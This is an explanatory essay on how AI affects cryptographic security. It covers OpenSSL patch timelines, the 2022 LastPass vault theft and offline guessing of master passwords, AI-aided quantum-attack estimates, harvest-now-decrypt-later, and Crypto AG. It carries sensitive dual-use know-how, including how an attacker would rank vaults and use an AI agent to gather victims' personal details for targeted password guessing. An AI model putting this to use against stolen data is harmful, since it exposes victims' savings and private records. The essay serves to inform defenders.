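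An attacker who finds a flaw in OpenSSL may have weeks or months to use it before a patch is released. OpenSSL released the patch for June's High-severity flaw 43 days after the report. Another flaw from June, which could help an attacker decrypt or forge certain messages, took 89 days to patch, and three more people reported it during that time. AISLE and Anthropic found the same flaw 63 days apart, and OpenSSL released the patch four weeks after the second report. If several researchers can find a flaw before it is patched, an attacker with similar tools might find it too.

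Maintainers also have to read all the reports. According to ThreatCluster's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Discovery Outpaces Remediation Efforts*, reports to OpenSSL rose from 9 to 70 a month, and more than 400 reports in a year led to only 43 published CVEs. Some of the rest are presumably duplicates or mistakes. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) describes the burden of worthless AI-written reports. But in a comment that Willison quotes, the software developer Willy Tarreau said that most reports to the security list for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, were correct. By April, he said, the list was receiving five to ten a day and had needed more maintainers.

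Attackers can also learn from a published patch where the flaw was. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known flaws in Linux. The model chose 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working attacks for more than half of them. One attack took half a day and cost less than $1,000.

Users can take much longer than that to install a patch. Many get OpenSSL through another company, which has to prepare its own update. OpenSSL published one Low-severity flaw on 25 August, and Red Hat's *Bug 2517564 (CVE-2026-54874)* (2026) lists updates from 14 to 17 September, about three weeks later. Customers then had to install them. Companies would probably release updates for a serious flaw sooner, but attackers would probably also act sooner.

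Some users won't get a patch. OpenSSL fixes its old 1.1.1 and 1.0.2 versions only for customers who pay for premium support. Support for version 3.6 ended on 1 November, according to stack.watch's *OpenSSL OpenSSL Popular Crypto Implementation Library*, just before OpenSSL published eight more flaws that month. Defenders seem to have the advantage in libraries with active maintainers and users who update promptly. Each newly published flaw gives attackers another way into a router or medical device that nobody updates.

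## The stolen LastPass vaults

In 2022, someone stole backups of the encrypted vaults where customers of the password manager LastPass kept their passwords and private notes. US investigators believe that thieves later opened some of these vaults and used what they found to steal cryptocurrency, including about $150 million from one victim. If the investigators are right, this is the clearest public case of attackers stealing encrypted data first and reading it later. The thieves probably guessed the customers' master passwords. There is no sign that they broke AES, the cipher that protected the vaults, or used AI.

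### How the attackers got the backups

LastPass kept backups of its customer database in Amazon's cloud storage. Downloading a readable copy required an access key for the storage and a second key that encrypted the backups. LastPass had also encrypted the second key, and only four senior employees could decrypt it, using information they stored in their own work vaults.

The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025), from the UK's data protection regulator, describes how attackers collected everything they needed in August 2022. They broke into a software developer's laptop and copied 14 collections of source code, which included the encrypted key. They also broke into the home computer of one of the four senior employees through a known flaw in Plex, a media-streaming program. They installed a keylogger, which records what the user types, and captured his master password. They used a stolen browser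 cookie to get past the second login check. This senior engineer had linked his personal and work vaults, so the same password opened both. The work vault contained the missing keys.

The attackers copied the backups between 19 August and 22 September. Amazon's monitoring raised an alert on 15 October, but staff were confused about who should investigate, and LastPass's security team didn't hear of it until 2 November. On 22 December, LastPass told customers that the stolen data included their vaults.

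### What the attackers could read immediately

The breach exposed backups of roughly 30 million vaults, according to TRM Labs' *TRM Traces Stolen Crypto from 2022 LastPass Breach*. The ICO counted 1,216,107 that belonged to people in the UK.

Usernames, passwords, secure notes and saved form data in the vaults remained encrypted with each customer's own key, but the addresses of the websites where customers had accounts did not have this protection. The attackers also obtained email addresses and IP addresses, and for some customers names, phone numbers and billing addresses. LastPass had protected this information only with its own keys, which the attackers had.

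So they could see who had saved a login for a cryptocurrency exchange before they opened a single vault.

### Turning a password into a key

LastPass doesn't store master passwords. Each time a customer logs in, their device uses the password to calculate a 256-bit AES key with a standard method called PBKDF2. This method combines the password with the username and puts the result through a hash function repeatedly, by default 100,100 times in 2022. The device then did one more round to produce a separate value, which it sent to LastPass to prove that the customer knew the password.

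A customer barely notices the delay from 100,100 rounds, but an attacker has to repeat them for every guess. The username acts as a "salt", so two customers with the same password get different keys. An attacker therefore can't calculate the key for a common password once and try it on every vault. The salt doesn't need to be secret, and here it wasn't, because LastPass usernames are email addresses.

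Someone with a copy of a vault can guess its master password on their own computers. They calculate the key from each guess and try it on an encrypted entry. A wrong key produces gibberish. LastPass can't see or limit the attempts, and the second login check doesn't help because it isn't used to calculate the key. Changing the master password doesn't help either, since the stolen copy still opens with the old one.

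### How long guessing takes

If every candidate password is equally likely, the attacker will on average find the right one halfway through:

average time = (number of candidates ÷ 2) × rounds per guess ÷ rounds per second

The table assumes 10 billion rounds a second. In benchmarks of the password-cracking program Hashcat, one RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card from 2022, runs slightly slower than that. The first column of times is for an older account with 5,000 rounds, and the last is for one with LastPass's current default of 600,000.

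| Master password | Candidates | 5,000 rounds | 100,100 rounds | 600,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the 10 million most common | 10^7 | 2.5 seconds | 50 seconds | 5 minutes |
| 8 random lowercase letters | 2.1 × 10^11 | 14.5 hours | 12 days | 73 days |
| 4 random words from a list of 7,776 | 3.7 × 10^15 | 29 years | 580 years | 3,500 years |
| 12 random keyboard characters | 4.8 × 10^23 | 3.8 billion years | 75 billion years | 450 billion years |

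Using 1,000 cards would divide all these times by 1,000. A password of four random words would then last about seven months at 100,100 rounds and 11 days at 5,000.

A better password slows guessing more than extra rounds do. Going from 5,000 rounds to 600,000 makes guessing 120 times slower, while adding two random keyboard characters to the password makes it more than 8,000 times slower. But the number of rounds mattered a great deal for customers with mediocre passwords. KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a news site about computer crime, reports that many of the people who lost cryptocurrency were among LastPass's oldest customers and had fairly simple master passwords. LastPass had raised the number of rounds for new customers several times, but researchers found strong indications that it never upgraded many of the older accounts.

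In December 2022, LastPass told customers who followed its default settings that guessing their master password would take "millions of years" with generally available technology, and that they didn't need to do anything. That estimate is true of a password like the one in the last row, but not of every 12-character password. A surname followed by a year and an exclamation mark may be just as long and still appear early in an attacker's list of guesses.

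### The cryptocurrency thefts

A cryptocurrency owner controls the money with a private key, or with a "seed phrase", a series of words from which software can calculate the keys. Anyone who has either can take the money, and no bank can reverse the payment. Many people kept their keys or seed phrases in LastPass's secure notes. After the theft, they could protect their money only by moving it to a new wallet, because nobody can change the key to an existing wallet.

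Security researchers Nick Bax and Taylor Monahan worked with dozens of people who had each lost six-figure sums. They found none of the usual signs, such as a hijacked email account or phone number. But all the victims had stored their seed phrase in LastPass's secure notes before the 2022 breaches. This is good circumstantial evidence that the thieves got the seed phrases from the stolen vaults, especially because the victims seemed to have little else in common.

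The largest theft took place on 30 January 2024, when someone took about 283 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP, then worth about $150 million, from one person's wallets. The blockchain investigator ZachXBT identified the victim as Chris Larsen, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Forfeiture* (2025) asks a court to let the government keep about $23.6 million that agents had traced and seized. A colleague of the victim told agents that he or she had typed the private keys into a secure note in an online password manager and destroyed the paper copies. The complaint describes a password manager that was breached in August and November 2022, but doesn't name LastPass.

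The agents give three main reasons for connecting the theft to the breach. The FBI had told them that criminals used data from several other victims' vaults to steal cryptocurrency. A preliminary examination of the colleague's devices found no sign that anyone had broken into them. The thieves also moved the money quickly through many accounts, as they had in the other cases. This last reason is weak, because cryptocurrency thieves often do this, according to the complaint itself.

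The colleague also said that the master password was "long" and "unique". If it was random too, the arithmetic above makes guessing implausible. But a long password that nobody else uses can still be guessable, such as a line from a song with a few numbers added. Four devices also had access to the vault, and each could stay logged in for 30 days, so someone might have got in through one of them without leaving traces. The case for guessing is therefore stronger for the dozens of smaller thefts than for the largest one.

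TRM Labs, which sells blockchain-tracing services, followed more than $35 million from later thefts. In late 2024 and early 2025, about $28 million of this passed through one mixing service, which pools many people's payments to hide where they came from. Another $7 million came from thefts TRM Labs identified in September 2025. The thieves loaded the stolen keys into the same wallet software and sent the money to Russian exchanges, which suggests that one group carried out many of the thefts. But blockchain records don't show how a thief learned a key, and TRM Labs says it can't confirm who broke into LastPass.

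Other totals overlap with these. ITPro's *LastPass hit with ICO fine after 2022 data breach* cites ZachXBT's estimate that thieves took $12.38 million from LastPass users on 16 and 17 December 2024, dates that TRM Labs' first figure also covers. Monahan puts the total since the breach at hundreds of millions of dollars.

### LastPass's response and the penalties

LastPass told KrebsOnSecurity in March 2025 that law enforcement had not made it aware of "any conclusive evidence" connecting cryptocurrency thefts to the breach. The ICO said it had seen no evidence in its investigation that anyone had read the vault data unencrypted. These statements are weak evidence against the American findings, because guessing passwords offline leaves nothing in LastPass's records and the ICO was mainly investigating how the company had protected its backups.

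The ICO fined LastPass £1,228,283 in November 2025, after proposing £2,696,745. It faulted the company for letting senior staff open their work vaults on personal devices and link those vaults to their personal ones, and found nothing wrong with the encryption. It classed the violations as low in seriousness, partly because it had no evidence of material harm to customers.

Customers also sued. Bloomberg Government's *LastPass Agrees to Reimburse Crypto in Data Breach Settlement* (2025) reports that LastPass agreed to pay at least $8.2 million in the US and to offer up to $16.25 million for lost cryptocurrency, while denying wrongdoing. Daily Hive's *A multimillion-dollar settlement was just approved* (2026) reports that a court approved a separate Canadian settlement of US$3 million.

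### Better guesses

AI could help someone who has stolen vaults like these to guess likelier passwords first. Conventional tools start with leaked passwords and alter them by fixed rules, such as capitalising the first letter or adding a year. An AI model trained on leaked passwords generates new ones that resemble them.

The best-known measurements of AI password guessing predate today's models, so they are a poor guide to what an attacker could do now. *PassGAN* (Hitaj, Gasti and colleagues, 2017) added a neural network's guesses to Hashcat's and matched 51% to 73% more leaked passwords than Hashcat alone. The combined list was longer, so some of the gain may have come from making more guesses. *PassGPT* (Rando, Perez-Cruz and Hitaj, 2023) used a language model and guessed twice as many previously unseen passwords as neural networks like PassGAN.

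Machine-learning models generate password guesses more slowly than simple rules do, but this hardly matters for a vault protected by 100,100 rounds of hashing. One graphics card can test only about 100,000 passwords a second against such a vault, so the attacker has time to choose good guesses.

Personal details about the victim also make a password easier to guess. In *Targeted Online Password Guessing* (2016), Wang, Zhang and colleagues gave their program such details and a password that the same person had used on another site. The program guessed more than 73% of ordinary users' passwords within 100 attempts, and more than 32% of security-conscious users' passwords. It didn't require a language model, but somebody had to supply the details. An AI agent could start from the names and email addresses in the LastPass backups and search social media, public records and old leaks for relatives,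 pets, former addresses and reused passwords.

Suppose a customer's password combines a grandchild's name, a street and a year. If it is the trillionth guess on a general list, one card would take 116 days to reach it at 100,100 rounds per guess. If it is the billionth guess on a list based on the customer's family, the card would take less than three hours.

The attacker would still have to decide which vaults to attack. Trying the 10 million most common passwords on all 30 million vaults would take one card about 95 years, or 1,000 cards about five weeks. More thorough guessing would be practical only for selected customers. A simple program can already use the unencrypted website addresses to pick out people with cryptocurrency accounts. AI could also use public information to estimate who is rich or has an important job.

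AI would probably be less useful to a cryptocurrency thief once the vaults were open, because an ordinary program can find seed phrases, which usually consist of 12 or 24 words from a standard list of 2,048. A language model would be more useful for notes that don't follow a pattern, such as a description of where someone keeps a spare key, the login details for an employer's network or a secret that could be used for extortion. It could rank these by likely value, and the cost would depend mostly on the amount of text.

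### Why random passwords resist AI

All these methods work by trying likely passwords first. If a computer picks 12 keyboard characters at random, each of the 4.8 × 10^23 possible passwords is equally likely, so an attacker will on average have to try half of them, whatever the order. Knowing the owner's birthday, pets and other passwords doesn't help, and neither does a better model, because a random password has no pattern to find.

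The attacker's only remaining option is faster hardware. A million graphics cards would need an average of 75,000 years at 100,100 rounds, and 3,800 years even at 5,000. Six words chosen at random from the list of 7,776 are about half as strong and easier to remember. The words have to come from a computer or dice, because people trying to pick at random tend to pick familiar words.

A random password would protect a customer whose vault is among the stolen backups, provided that the customer chose it before the theft. It wouldn't have protected the LastPass engineer, because the attacker's keylogger would have recorded any password the engineer typed.

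## Encrypted traffic recorded now and read later

Someone who records an encrypted web session can't try to unlock it by guessing passwords, as the people who stole the LastPass vaults could, because the browser and the website agreed on a random key and then deleted it. The eavesdropper has to break the public-key exchange that produced the key, and nobody has published a way to do that on an existing machine. But they can keep the recording until somebody does. The network company Cloudflare (2026) considers this practice, known as "harvest now, decrypt later", the main danger from quantum computers as long as such machines remain far off.

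How much an eavesdropper could eventually read depends on what they have stored, how long each key takes to break and what it costs to go through the decrypted data. AI affects the last two. It has helped researchers design quantum attacks that need smaller machines, and it can read far more text than any agency could hire people to read.

### What an eavesdropper has to record

To be useful, a recording must include the start of the session, when the two computers send each other g^s and g^r. These messages travel unencrypted because the computers don't share a key yet. Without them, the eavesdropper has only AES ciphertext, and breaking elliptic curves wouldn't help read it. Encrypted email is easier to collect because each message carries its own encrypted key, so a copy of the message is enough.

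The eavesdropper can record at any point along the route, such as a Wi-Fi network, an internet provider or an undersea cable. They can't search the contents, so they must choose what to keep based on who is communicating, when, and how much data is sent. A billion emails of 500 tokens each, or about 2,000 characters, take up roughly two terabytes without attachments, which fits on one ordinary disk. Video takes up far more space than text and is less likely to be secret.

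Little is publicly known about who records encrypted traffic to read later. Governments have tapped cables for decades, and documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 show that the US National Security Agency's rules let it keep encrypted messages for as long as they might be useful to its codebreakers. But no government has said how much ciphertext it is storing in the hope of decrypting it with a quantum computer. Outsiders can't easily measure the amount, because copying traffic doesn't disturb the connection.

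### One key or a million

Many websites used to set up sessions with RSA. The browser generated a secret, encrypted it with the site's public key and sent it. The site might keep the same key for years, so anyone who broke that key could read every session they had recorded in that time.

With forward secrecy, each session has its own temporary keys instead. This doesn't stop an attacker with a quantum computer, who can calculate the session key from the recorded g^s and g^r. But the attacker has to do a separate calculation for each session, because the answer for one doesn't help with the next.

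Encrypted email usually lacks forward secrecy. If a lawyer has used the same RSA key for ten years, someone who breaks that key can read ten years of messages, whereas breaking one web session might reveal only a single visit to a bank's website.

### How Shor's algorithm works

Shor's algorithm breaks RSA and elliptic curves by finding a repeating pattern. In the example at the start, the RSA public key contained the number 33. If an attacker raises 5 to successive powers and divides each result by 33, the remainders are 5, 25, 26, 31, 23, 16, 14, 4, 20 and 1, and then the same ten numbers again. The pattern has a period of 10, so 5^10 − 1 is a multiple of 33.

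The attacker can split 5^10 − 1 into (5^5 − 1) × (5^5 + 1). Since 5^5 leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 33, 22 × 24 is a multiple of 33. The number 22 shares the factor 11 with 33, and 24 shares the factor 3. The attacker now has both primes and can work out the private key. If a starting number fails, as 2 does, the attacker tries another.

An ordinary computer can do all of this quickly except find the period, which may have hundreds of digits when the RSA number has 2,048 bits. A quantum computer can combine a huge number of exponents in a single quantum state and calculate the remainders for all of them together. Measuring the result immediately would give only one random remainder, so the algorithm first applies an operation called the quantum Fourier transform. This makes values that don't fit the period mostly cancel out, as sound waves can. The measurement then gives a number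 from which an ordinary computer can usually work out the period.

For elliptic curves, the attacker knows g and h = g^s and wants to find s. They look for repeats in g^a × h^b. Adding s to a and subtracting 1 from b leaves the result unchanged, so the pattern of repeats reveals s. AES has no such pattern, so Shor's algorithm doesn't break it.

### The estimates of March 2026

Qubits make errors so often that a quantum computer has to combine many physical qubits into each reliable "logical" qubit. The number of physical qubits largely determines how hard the machine is to build. The running time depends mostly on the number of Toffoli gates, operations that flip one qubit if two others are both 1. These gates take a lot of computing resources to carry out reliably.

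In 2019, researchers estimated that breaking RSA with a 2,048-bit key would take 20 million physical qubits, and by 2025 the estimate had fallen below one million, according to Quanta Magazine's *New Advances Bring the Era of Quantum Computers Closer Than Ever* (2026). Existing machines typically have hundreds of qubits. At the end of March 2026, two teams published much lower estimates on the same day.

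The first team, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) at Google Quantum AI, estimates in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key in 18 to 23 minutes. One version of the attack uses 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates, and the other uses 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million gates. The team assumes superconducting qubits in a flat grid, each connected to four neighbours, with one error per thousand operations. It also assumes that the control electronics react in 10 millionths of a second and that each Toffoli gate takes 50% longer, or 15 millionths of a second. At that speed, 70 million gates take 1,050 seconds, or about 18 minutes.

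Half of this calculation depends only on the curve, which many users share. An attacker could do that half in advance and would then need only about nine minutes after learning a particular public key. This matters most for cryptocurrency, where a thief may have to act before the network records a payment, and less for decrypting ten-year-old recordings, where there is no such deadline.

Google withheld the circuits (the detailed sequences of operations) to prevent misuse. Instead, it published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify a claim without seeing the details behind it. The proof shows that Google has a circuit of the stated size that passed a test on 9,000 random inputs. It covers adding two points on the curve, the step that accounts for most of the work. It can't show that anyone will be able to build the machine.

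The second team came from Caltech and Oratomic, a company that several of its members founded to build such a computer. Their qubits are single atoms, which lasers hold in place and move. In *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 26,000 atoms could break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key in 10 days, and about 102,000 could break a 2,048-bit RSA key in 97 days. With 11,961 atoms, the elliptic-curve attack would take about 264 days. Both elliptic-curve estimates rely on Google's circuits.

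The machine needs so few atoms because it can bring distant ones together, which allows much more compact error correction. But it is slow. The estimates assume that it can check all its atoms for errors once every millisecond, but a recent experiment on a smaller system took several milliseconds. A 10-day calculation would need about 860 million rounds of these checks. Mark Saffman, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison who also works for a company building atomic quantum computers, told Quanta Magazine that he would like to see a million rounds on 100 or 1,000 qubits first.

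Experimenters have held 6,100 atoms in place at once without using them to calculate, and have run error-corrected operations on up to about 500. Cain and colleagues call their fastest estimates preliminary, and those estimates depend on running many operations in parallel and on error-correcting codes that the team hadn't yet published. Ostrovsky (2026) reports in *AI Helped Spark a Quantum Breakthrough. The World 'Is Not Prepared'* that Jeff Thompson of Princeton, who runs a competing company, pointed out that it is "very easy" to reduce the estimated size of the computer by assuming better qubits.

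### What AI contributed

AI played a large part in the Caltech design. An error-correcting code spreads information over many qubits so that it survives when some of them fail. There are many possible codes, and small changes can make a large difference. Robert Huang, a member of the team, said that its key algorithms at first performed "about 1,000 times worse". He tried OpenEvolve, a program that uses language models to propose changes to an algorithm, tests the results and builds on the best ones.

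The search produced a code that needs about four atoms for each logical qubit and can survive 20 to 24 serious errors. An earlier high-performing code needed 12 qubits for each logical qubit and could survive up to 12 errors. The AI also found a decoder, which identifies errors and how to correct them. Huang and his colleagues then spent months checking the result. Huang thinks that without AI his team would have tried a few ideas and given up. John Preskill, another member of the team, said people still drove the research by choosing the questions and guiding the AI towards useful answers.

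Google's paper describes its circuits as the work of its own team. Entrants in a public competition, ecdsa.fail, later improved on them using AI coding agents. The organisers took Google's testing program and invited anyone to submit a better circuit for adding points on the curve. More than 100 people entered, most without a background in quantum computing. They cut the number of Toffoli gates roughly in half, according to *Leveraging verifiable structure in quantum circuits to find more efficient compilations* (Khattar, Rubin and colleagues, 2026). If the number of qubits stayed the same, this would roughly halve the running time too.

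People without specialist knowledge could do this because an ordinary computer can check the circuits in seconds. The most demanding parts of Shor's algorithm are arithmetic, and a circuit that adds correctly on ordinary inputs will also add correctly on quantum combinations of them, provided that it erases its intermediate results. The tester chooses inputs by a rule that depends on the circuit, so an entrant can't prepare answers in advance. Khattar and colleagues calculate that a circuit that passes 10,240 random tests almost certainly fails on less than 1% of inputs. The AI Frontiers essay predicted that this sort of quick, reliable feedback would help AI with cryptanalysis, and it did in this case.

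### Fewer gates for RSA

AI contributed even more to *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis*, a paper dated 22 November. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) credit OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the main improvements to the algorithm and the circuits. The researchers, most of them at Tsinghua University or a quantum computing company in Beijing, checked the proofs and circuits themselves.

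They started from a 2025 design by Craig Gidney of Google, which avoids most arithmetic on 2,048-bit numbers by working with remainders. For example, 7 times 8 can be worked out from the remainders left when each number is divided by 3, 5 and 7. These are 1, 2 and 0 for 7, and 2, 3 and 1 for 8. Multiplying them in pairs, and again keeping only remainders, gives 2, 1 and 0. The only number below 105 with those remainders is 56. The real calculation uses about 20,000 primes of up to 20 bits each.

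Gidney's design looks up values in a table separately for each prime. In the new one, a single look-up serves up to 24 primes, and other changes keep the extra working space small. The result needs 2,433 logical qubits and 978 million Toffoli gates. Gidney's published version needs only 1,435 logical qubits but 6.4 billion gates. Compared with the best version of his design that needs no more qubits than the new one, the number of gates falls by 78%. (A stricter way of counting puts the total just over a billion, but a slightly larger circuit stays below a billion on either count.)

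Some of the savings come from storing numbers in fewer bits, which has around a one in ten billion chance of causing an error. Random tests can't detect errors that rare, so the researchers calculated an upper limit on the chance instead. They also checked six representative circuits gate by gate, covering every prime. This was harder to verify than a circuit for adding two points, and AI-generated circuits will probably need more checks of this kind as they get larger.

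Li and colleagues don't turn the saving into a running time. Their circuits need many more of the simpler operations, up to nearly 90 for each Toffoli gate compared with about 13 in their smallest design, and these could use up part of the saving, depending on how engineers arrange the qubits. Other designs are also improving. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) estimates that breaking RSA would take 3.14 days and 22,593 "cat qubits", a type designed to suppress one kind of error.

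| Estimate | Key | Qubits | Running time | AI's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babbush and colleagues | 256-bit elliptic curve | Under 500,000 physical | 18 to 23 minutes | Later entrants used AI to halve the gates |
| Cain and colleagues | 256-bit elliptic curve | About 26,000 atoms | 10 days | Found error-correcting codes and a decoder |
| Cain and colleagues | 2,048-bit RSA | About 102,000 atoms | 97 days | The same |
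| Li and colleagues | 2,048-bit RSA | 2,433 logical | Not estimated | Generated the main improvements |

These are all designs for machines that don't exist. AI has reduced the size of the machine needed, but people still have to build it, and nothing in these papers shows that AI can speed up construction as much as it has improved the designs.

### Mosca's inequality

The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a simple test for whether someone should worry about harvest now, decrypt later. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number of years it will take to move to new encryption, and z the number of years until an attacker has a capable machine. There is a problem if

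x + y > z

The last message under the old encryption goes out after y years and has to stay secret until year x + y. If the machine arrives before then, an attacker can read at least some messages while they still need to be secret.

Nobody knows z, the number of years until a quantum computer can break current encryption. Ostrovsky cites a 2025 survey that put the chance of such a machine within ten years at 39%. Cloudflare infers from Google's priorities that Google is worried about one as early as 2030. The calculations below use four and ten years for z, and assume that moving to new encryption takes five years.

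A hospital sends a 30-year-old patient's psychiatric record to a specialist, and the patient wants it to stay private for 50 years. Then x + y is 55, far more than z in either case. Moving faster wouldn't solve the problem for this patient, because x alone exceeds z. If the machine arrives in ten years, an eavesdropper who recorded the transfer today could read the record for the last 40 of the 50 years.

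A company emails a draft of its quarterly earnings three weeks before publishing them, so x is about 0.06 years and x + y is about 5.06. If the machine takes ten years to arrive, which is longer than x + y, the company will have replaced its encryption in time. If the machine arrives in four years, an attacker could read drafts before publication for about a year, until the company finishes replacing its encryption. A draft sent today is safe in both cases because it will be public long before anyone can decrypt it.

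The speed of the machine also matters for the earnings draft, but not for the patient's record, which is exposed either way. An attacker who needs 10 days to break an elliptic-curve key could read the draft with 11 days to spare. One who needs 97 days to break an RSA key would be too late for that quarter, but could read the next quarter's draft immediately if the company still used the same key.

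People may also not learn z, the time until the encryption can be broken, until it is too late. Google has stopped publishing its attack circuits, and a government that built a capable machine might not announce it. The inequality also applies to a new attack that runs on ordinary computers, which could arrive with less warning because nobody would have to build a new machine.

### From ciphertext to plaintext

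Suppose an agency has a billion encrypted emails, 500 tokens long on average. How quickly it could decrypt them depends on how many keys protect them. The agency would have to break a million keys if the emails went to a million people who each used one long-term key, but a billion if each email travelled in its own web session with forward secrecy. The table shows how long one machine would take, running continuously.

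| Time to break one key | A million keys | A billion keys |
|---|---|---|
| 97 days (RSA, 102,000 atoms) | 266,000 years | 266 million years |
| 10 days (elliptic curve, 26,000 atoms) | 27,000 years | 27 million years |
| 18 minutes (elliptic curve, Google's design) | 34 years | 34,000 years |
| 1 second (an imagined attack on an ordinary computer) | 12 days | 32 years |

Attacking several keys together could reduce these times. Babbush and colleagues mention an earlier design by Daniel Litinski that needs about 200 million Toffoli gates to break a single elliptic-curve key, but only 50 million per key when many are attacked together. Even if this approach made Google's design four times faster, one machine would take more than 8,000 years to break a billion keys.

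The first quantum computers could decrypt only some of the recorded traffic. A machine that takes 10 days per key could break about 36 keys a year, and one that takes 18 minutes could break about 29,000. An agency would choose the key to an ambassador's email over the key to a stranger's shopping session. Cloudflare expects owners of early machines to first attack long-lived keys that give lasting access, such as those that sign software. But it thinks an owner of a faster machine might concentrate on decrypting recordings, because the victims could not detect it.

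The last row, by contrast, covers an attack that takes one second per key on an ordinary computer. If AI found one, a thousand computers could break a billion keys in 12 days. Forward secrecy would then do little to protect ordinary people, and the agency's main problem would be reading a billion emails. No such attack on full-size keys is publicly known.

### Reading a billion emails

A billion emails of 500 tokens each contain 500 billion tokens. At one minute per email, reading them all would take about 8,300 people a year of full-time work.

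A language model could read them for much less. Anthropic's July attack on AES cost roughly $100,000 for about a billion tokens, or $100 per million. That is a cautious upper estimate for reading email, which should cost far less because the attack used one of the company's most capable models and because reading tokens costs less than writing them. Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 cost $1 per million tokens for reading when it was released in October 2025.

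| Price per million tokens | Cost of reading 500 billion tokens once |
|---|---|
| $0.10 | $50,000 |
| $1 | $500,000 |
| $10 | $5 million |
| $100 | $50 million |

These figures don't include the cost of the model's answers. A 20-token answer for every email would add 20 billion tokens, costing $100,000 at $5 per million. An agency with its own computers could run a free model instead, so no company would see the emails. A large intelligence service could afford even the highest figure in the table, and a criminal group could afford the lower ones. The cost of reading the emails would therefore limit the damage much less than it once did.

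### Mistakes at that scale

Suppose the agency uses a model to search a billion emails for evidence of bribery, and one email in 100,000 contains some. If the model finds 95% of those 10,000 emails and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will produce 9,500 correct results and about ten million false alarms. Fewer than one in a thousand flagged emails will contain evidence of bribery.

The agency could have a better model reread the flagged emails, which contain about five billion tokens. At $10 per million tokens, this would cost $50,000. If the second model had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 9,000 correctly flagged emails and 100,000 false alarms would remain. At a minute each, one person could check them in about 1,800 hours, or roughly a year of work.

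But the two models' mistakes probably wouldn't be independent. An email that says "I'll bring the envelope to the minister" may mislead both if it is about a wedding card. Models can also confuse two people with the same name, take a joke literally or miss a private code that a colleague would recognise. A single email often makes sense only with the rest of the conversation, and including that would raise the cost. A model might also add a detail to its summary that isn't in the email.

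How much false alarms matter depends on how the decrypted data is used. Someone looking for passwords can test each one, so a false alarm does little harm. If a government detains people because a model flagged their email, almost all of those people could be innocent. An AI system that acted without a person checking its reading would make the same mistakes faster.

### What the defences do

The most important defence, post-quantum encryption, is already in wide use. By April 2026, it protected more than 65% of the human traffic reaching Cloudflare, and the share has since risen to about 70%. These figures cover only connections to Cloudflare's network, so they exclude other encrypted data, such as email archives and private company networks elsewhere.

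Most of these connections use a hybrid scheme. The browser and server run both an elliptic-curve exchange and an ML-KEM exchange, then combine the two secrets to produce the AES key. The elliptic-curve exchange is there in case someone finds an attack on ML-KEM that runs on ordinary computers.

But an eavesdropper who stores a hybrid session can wait until both halves are broken. November's theoretical attack on structured lattices didn't bring a practical break of ML-KEM noticeably closer, but it gives people with very long-lived secrets a reason not to assume the hybrid will protect them permanently.

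Nobody can be sure that the new algorithms will last, so Cloudflare recommends crypto-agility, which means building systems whose algorithms can be replaced later. A web browser has it because its maker can send out an update within days. A medical implant or a satellite with one algorithm built into its hardware may lack it. An agile system must also be able to turn the old algorithm off. Otherwise, an attacker with a quantum computer might impersonate one side of a connection and get the other to fall back on encryption that the attacker can break.

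Besides the 2030 and 2035 deadlines for US agencies, the National Security Agency requires national security systems to use quantum-resistant algorithms by the end of 2031, with some exceptions. Google and Cloudflare are both aiming for 2029. Much of Cloudflare's remaining work concerns digital signatures, which don't keep old recordings secret.

None of these measures protects ciphertext that someone has already copied. If a hospital sent a patient's file in 2020 using elliptic-curve key exchange and an attacker recorded the traffic, the recording contains everything needed to calculate the key, and the hospital can't add ML-KEM to the attacker's copy.

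Owners can sometimes make recorded data useless to whoever later decrypts it. Cloudflare advises organisations to turn off the old encryption and then change all the passwords and access tokens they sent through vulnerable systems. A bank can likewise issue a new card number, but a patient whose psychiatric record was captured has no similar remedy.

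## Crypto AG and how governments act on decrypted messages

An agency that records encrypted web traffic today can't read it until somebody can break the keys. During the Cold War, the CIA and its West German counterpart, the BND, avoided that wait by secretly owning Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to the governments of more than 120 countries. They rigged many of the machines. AI played no part in this, but few other cases show as much about what governments do with messages that the senders believe are secret.

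Most public knowledge of the operation comes from two leaked documents, a 96-page CIA history finished in 2004 and a German oral history from 2008. Miller (2020) described both for the Washington Post in *‘The intelligence coup of the century’*. The Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee (GPDel) also investigated, and its *Fall Crypto AG* (2020) accepts the CIA history as authentic but finds errors in the history's account of Switzerland. In the two leaked histories, the agencies were describing their own success, and they wrote little about how anyone used the intelligence.

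### A company with secret owners

Boris Hagelin, the company's Swedish founder, agreed with American intelligence in 1951 to sell his best machines only to countries the US approved, and older, weaker ones to everyone else. In 1970, when Hagelin was nearly 80, the CIA and the BND bought the company for about $5.75 million. A law firm in Liechtenstein hid their names. According to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, each agency held half the shares from 12 June 1970, and the CIA held all of them from 30 June 1994. The company's remaining assets went to new owners in 2018.

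At times, including in the 1980s, roughly 40% of the diplomatic cables and other foreign government messages that the US National Security Agency (NSA) decoded came from Crypto AG's machines. The company's customers included Iran, India, Pakistan, Italy and the Vatican. During Iran's war with Iraq, American agencies intercepted more than 19,000 Iranian messages sent on these machines and, according to the CIA history, could read 80% to 90% of Iran's communications.

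### How the machines leaked

An electronic cipher machine of this period combined each character of a message with a character from a long stream that looked random. The receiver's machine used the same key to produce the same stream and reverse the process. In the mid-1960s, an NSA analyst named Peter Jenks realised that a circuit could produce a stream that looked endless but repeated often enough for the NSA to detect the pattern.

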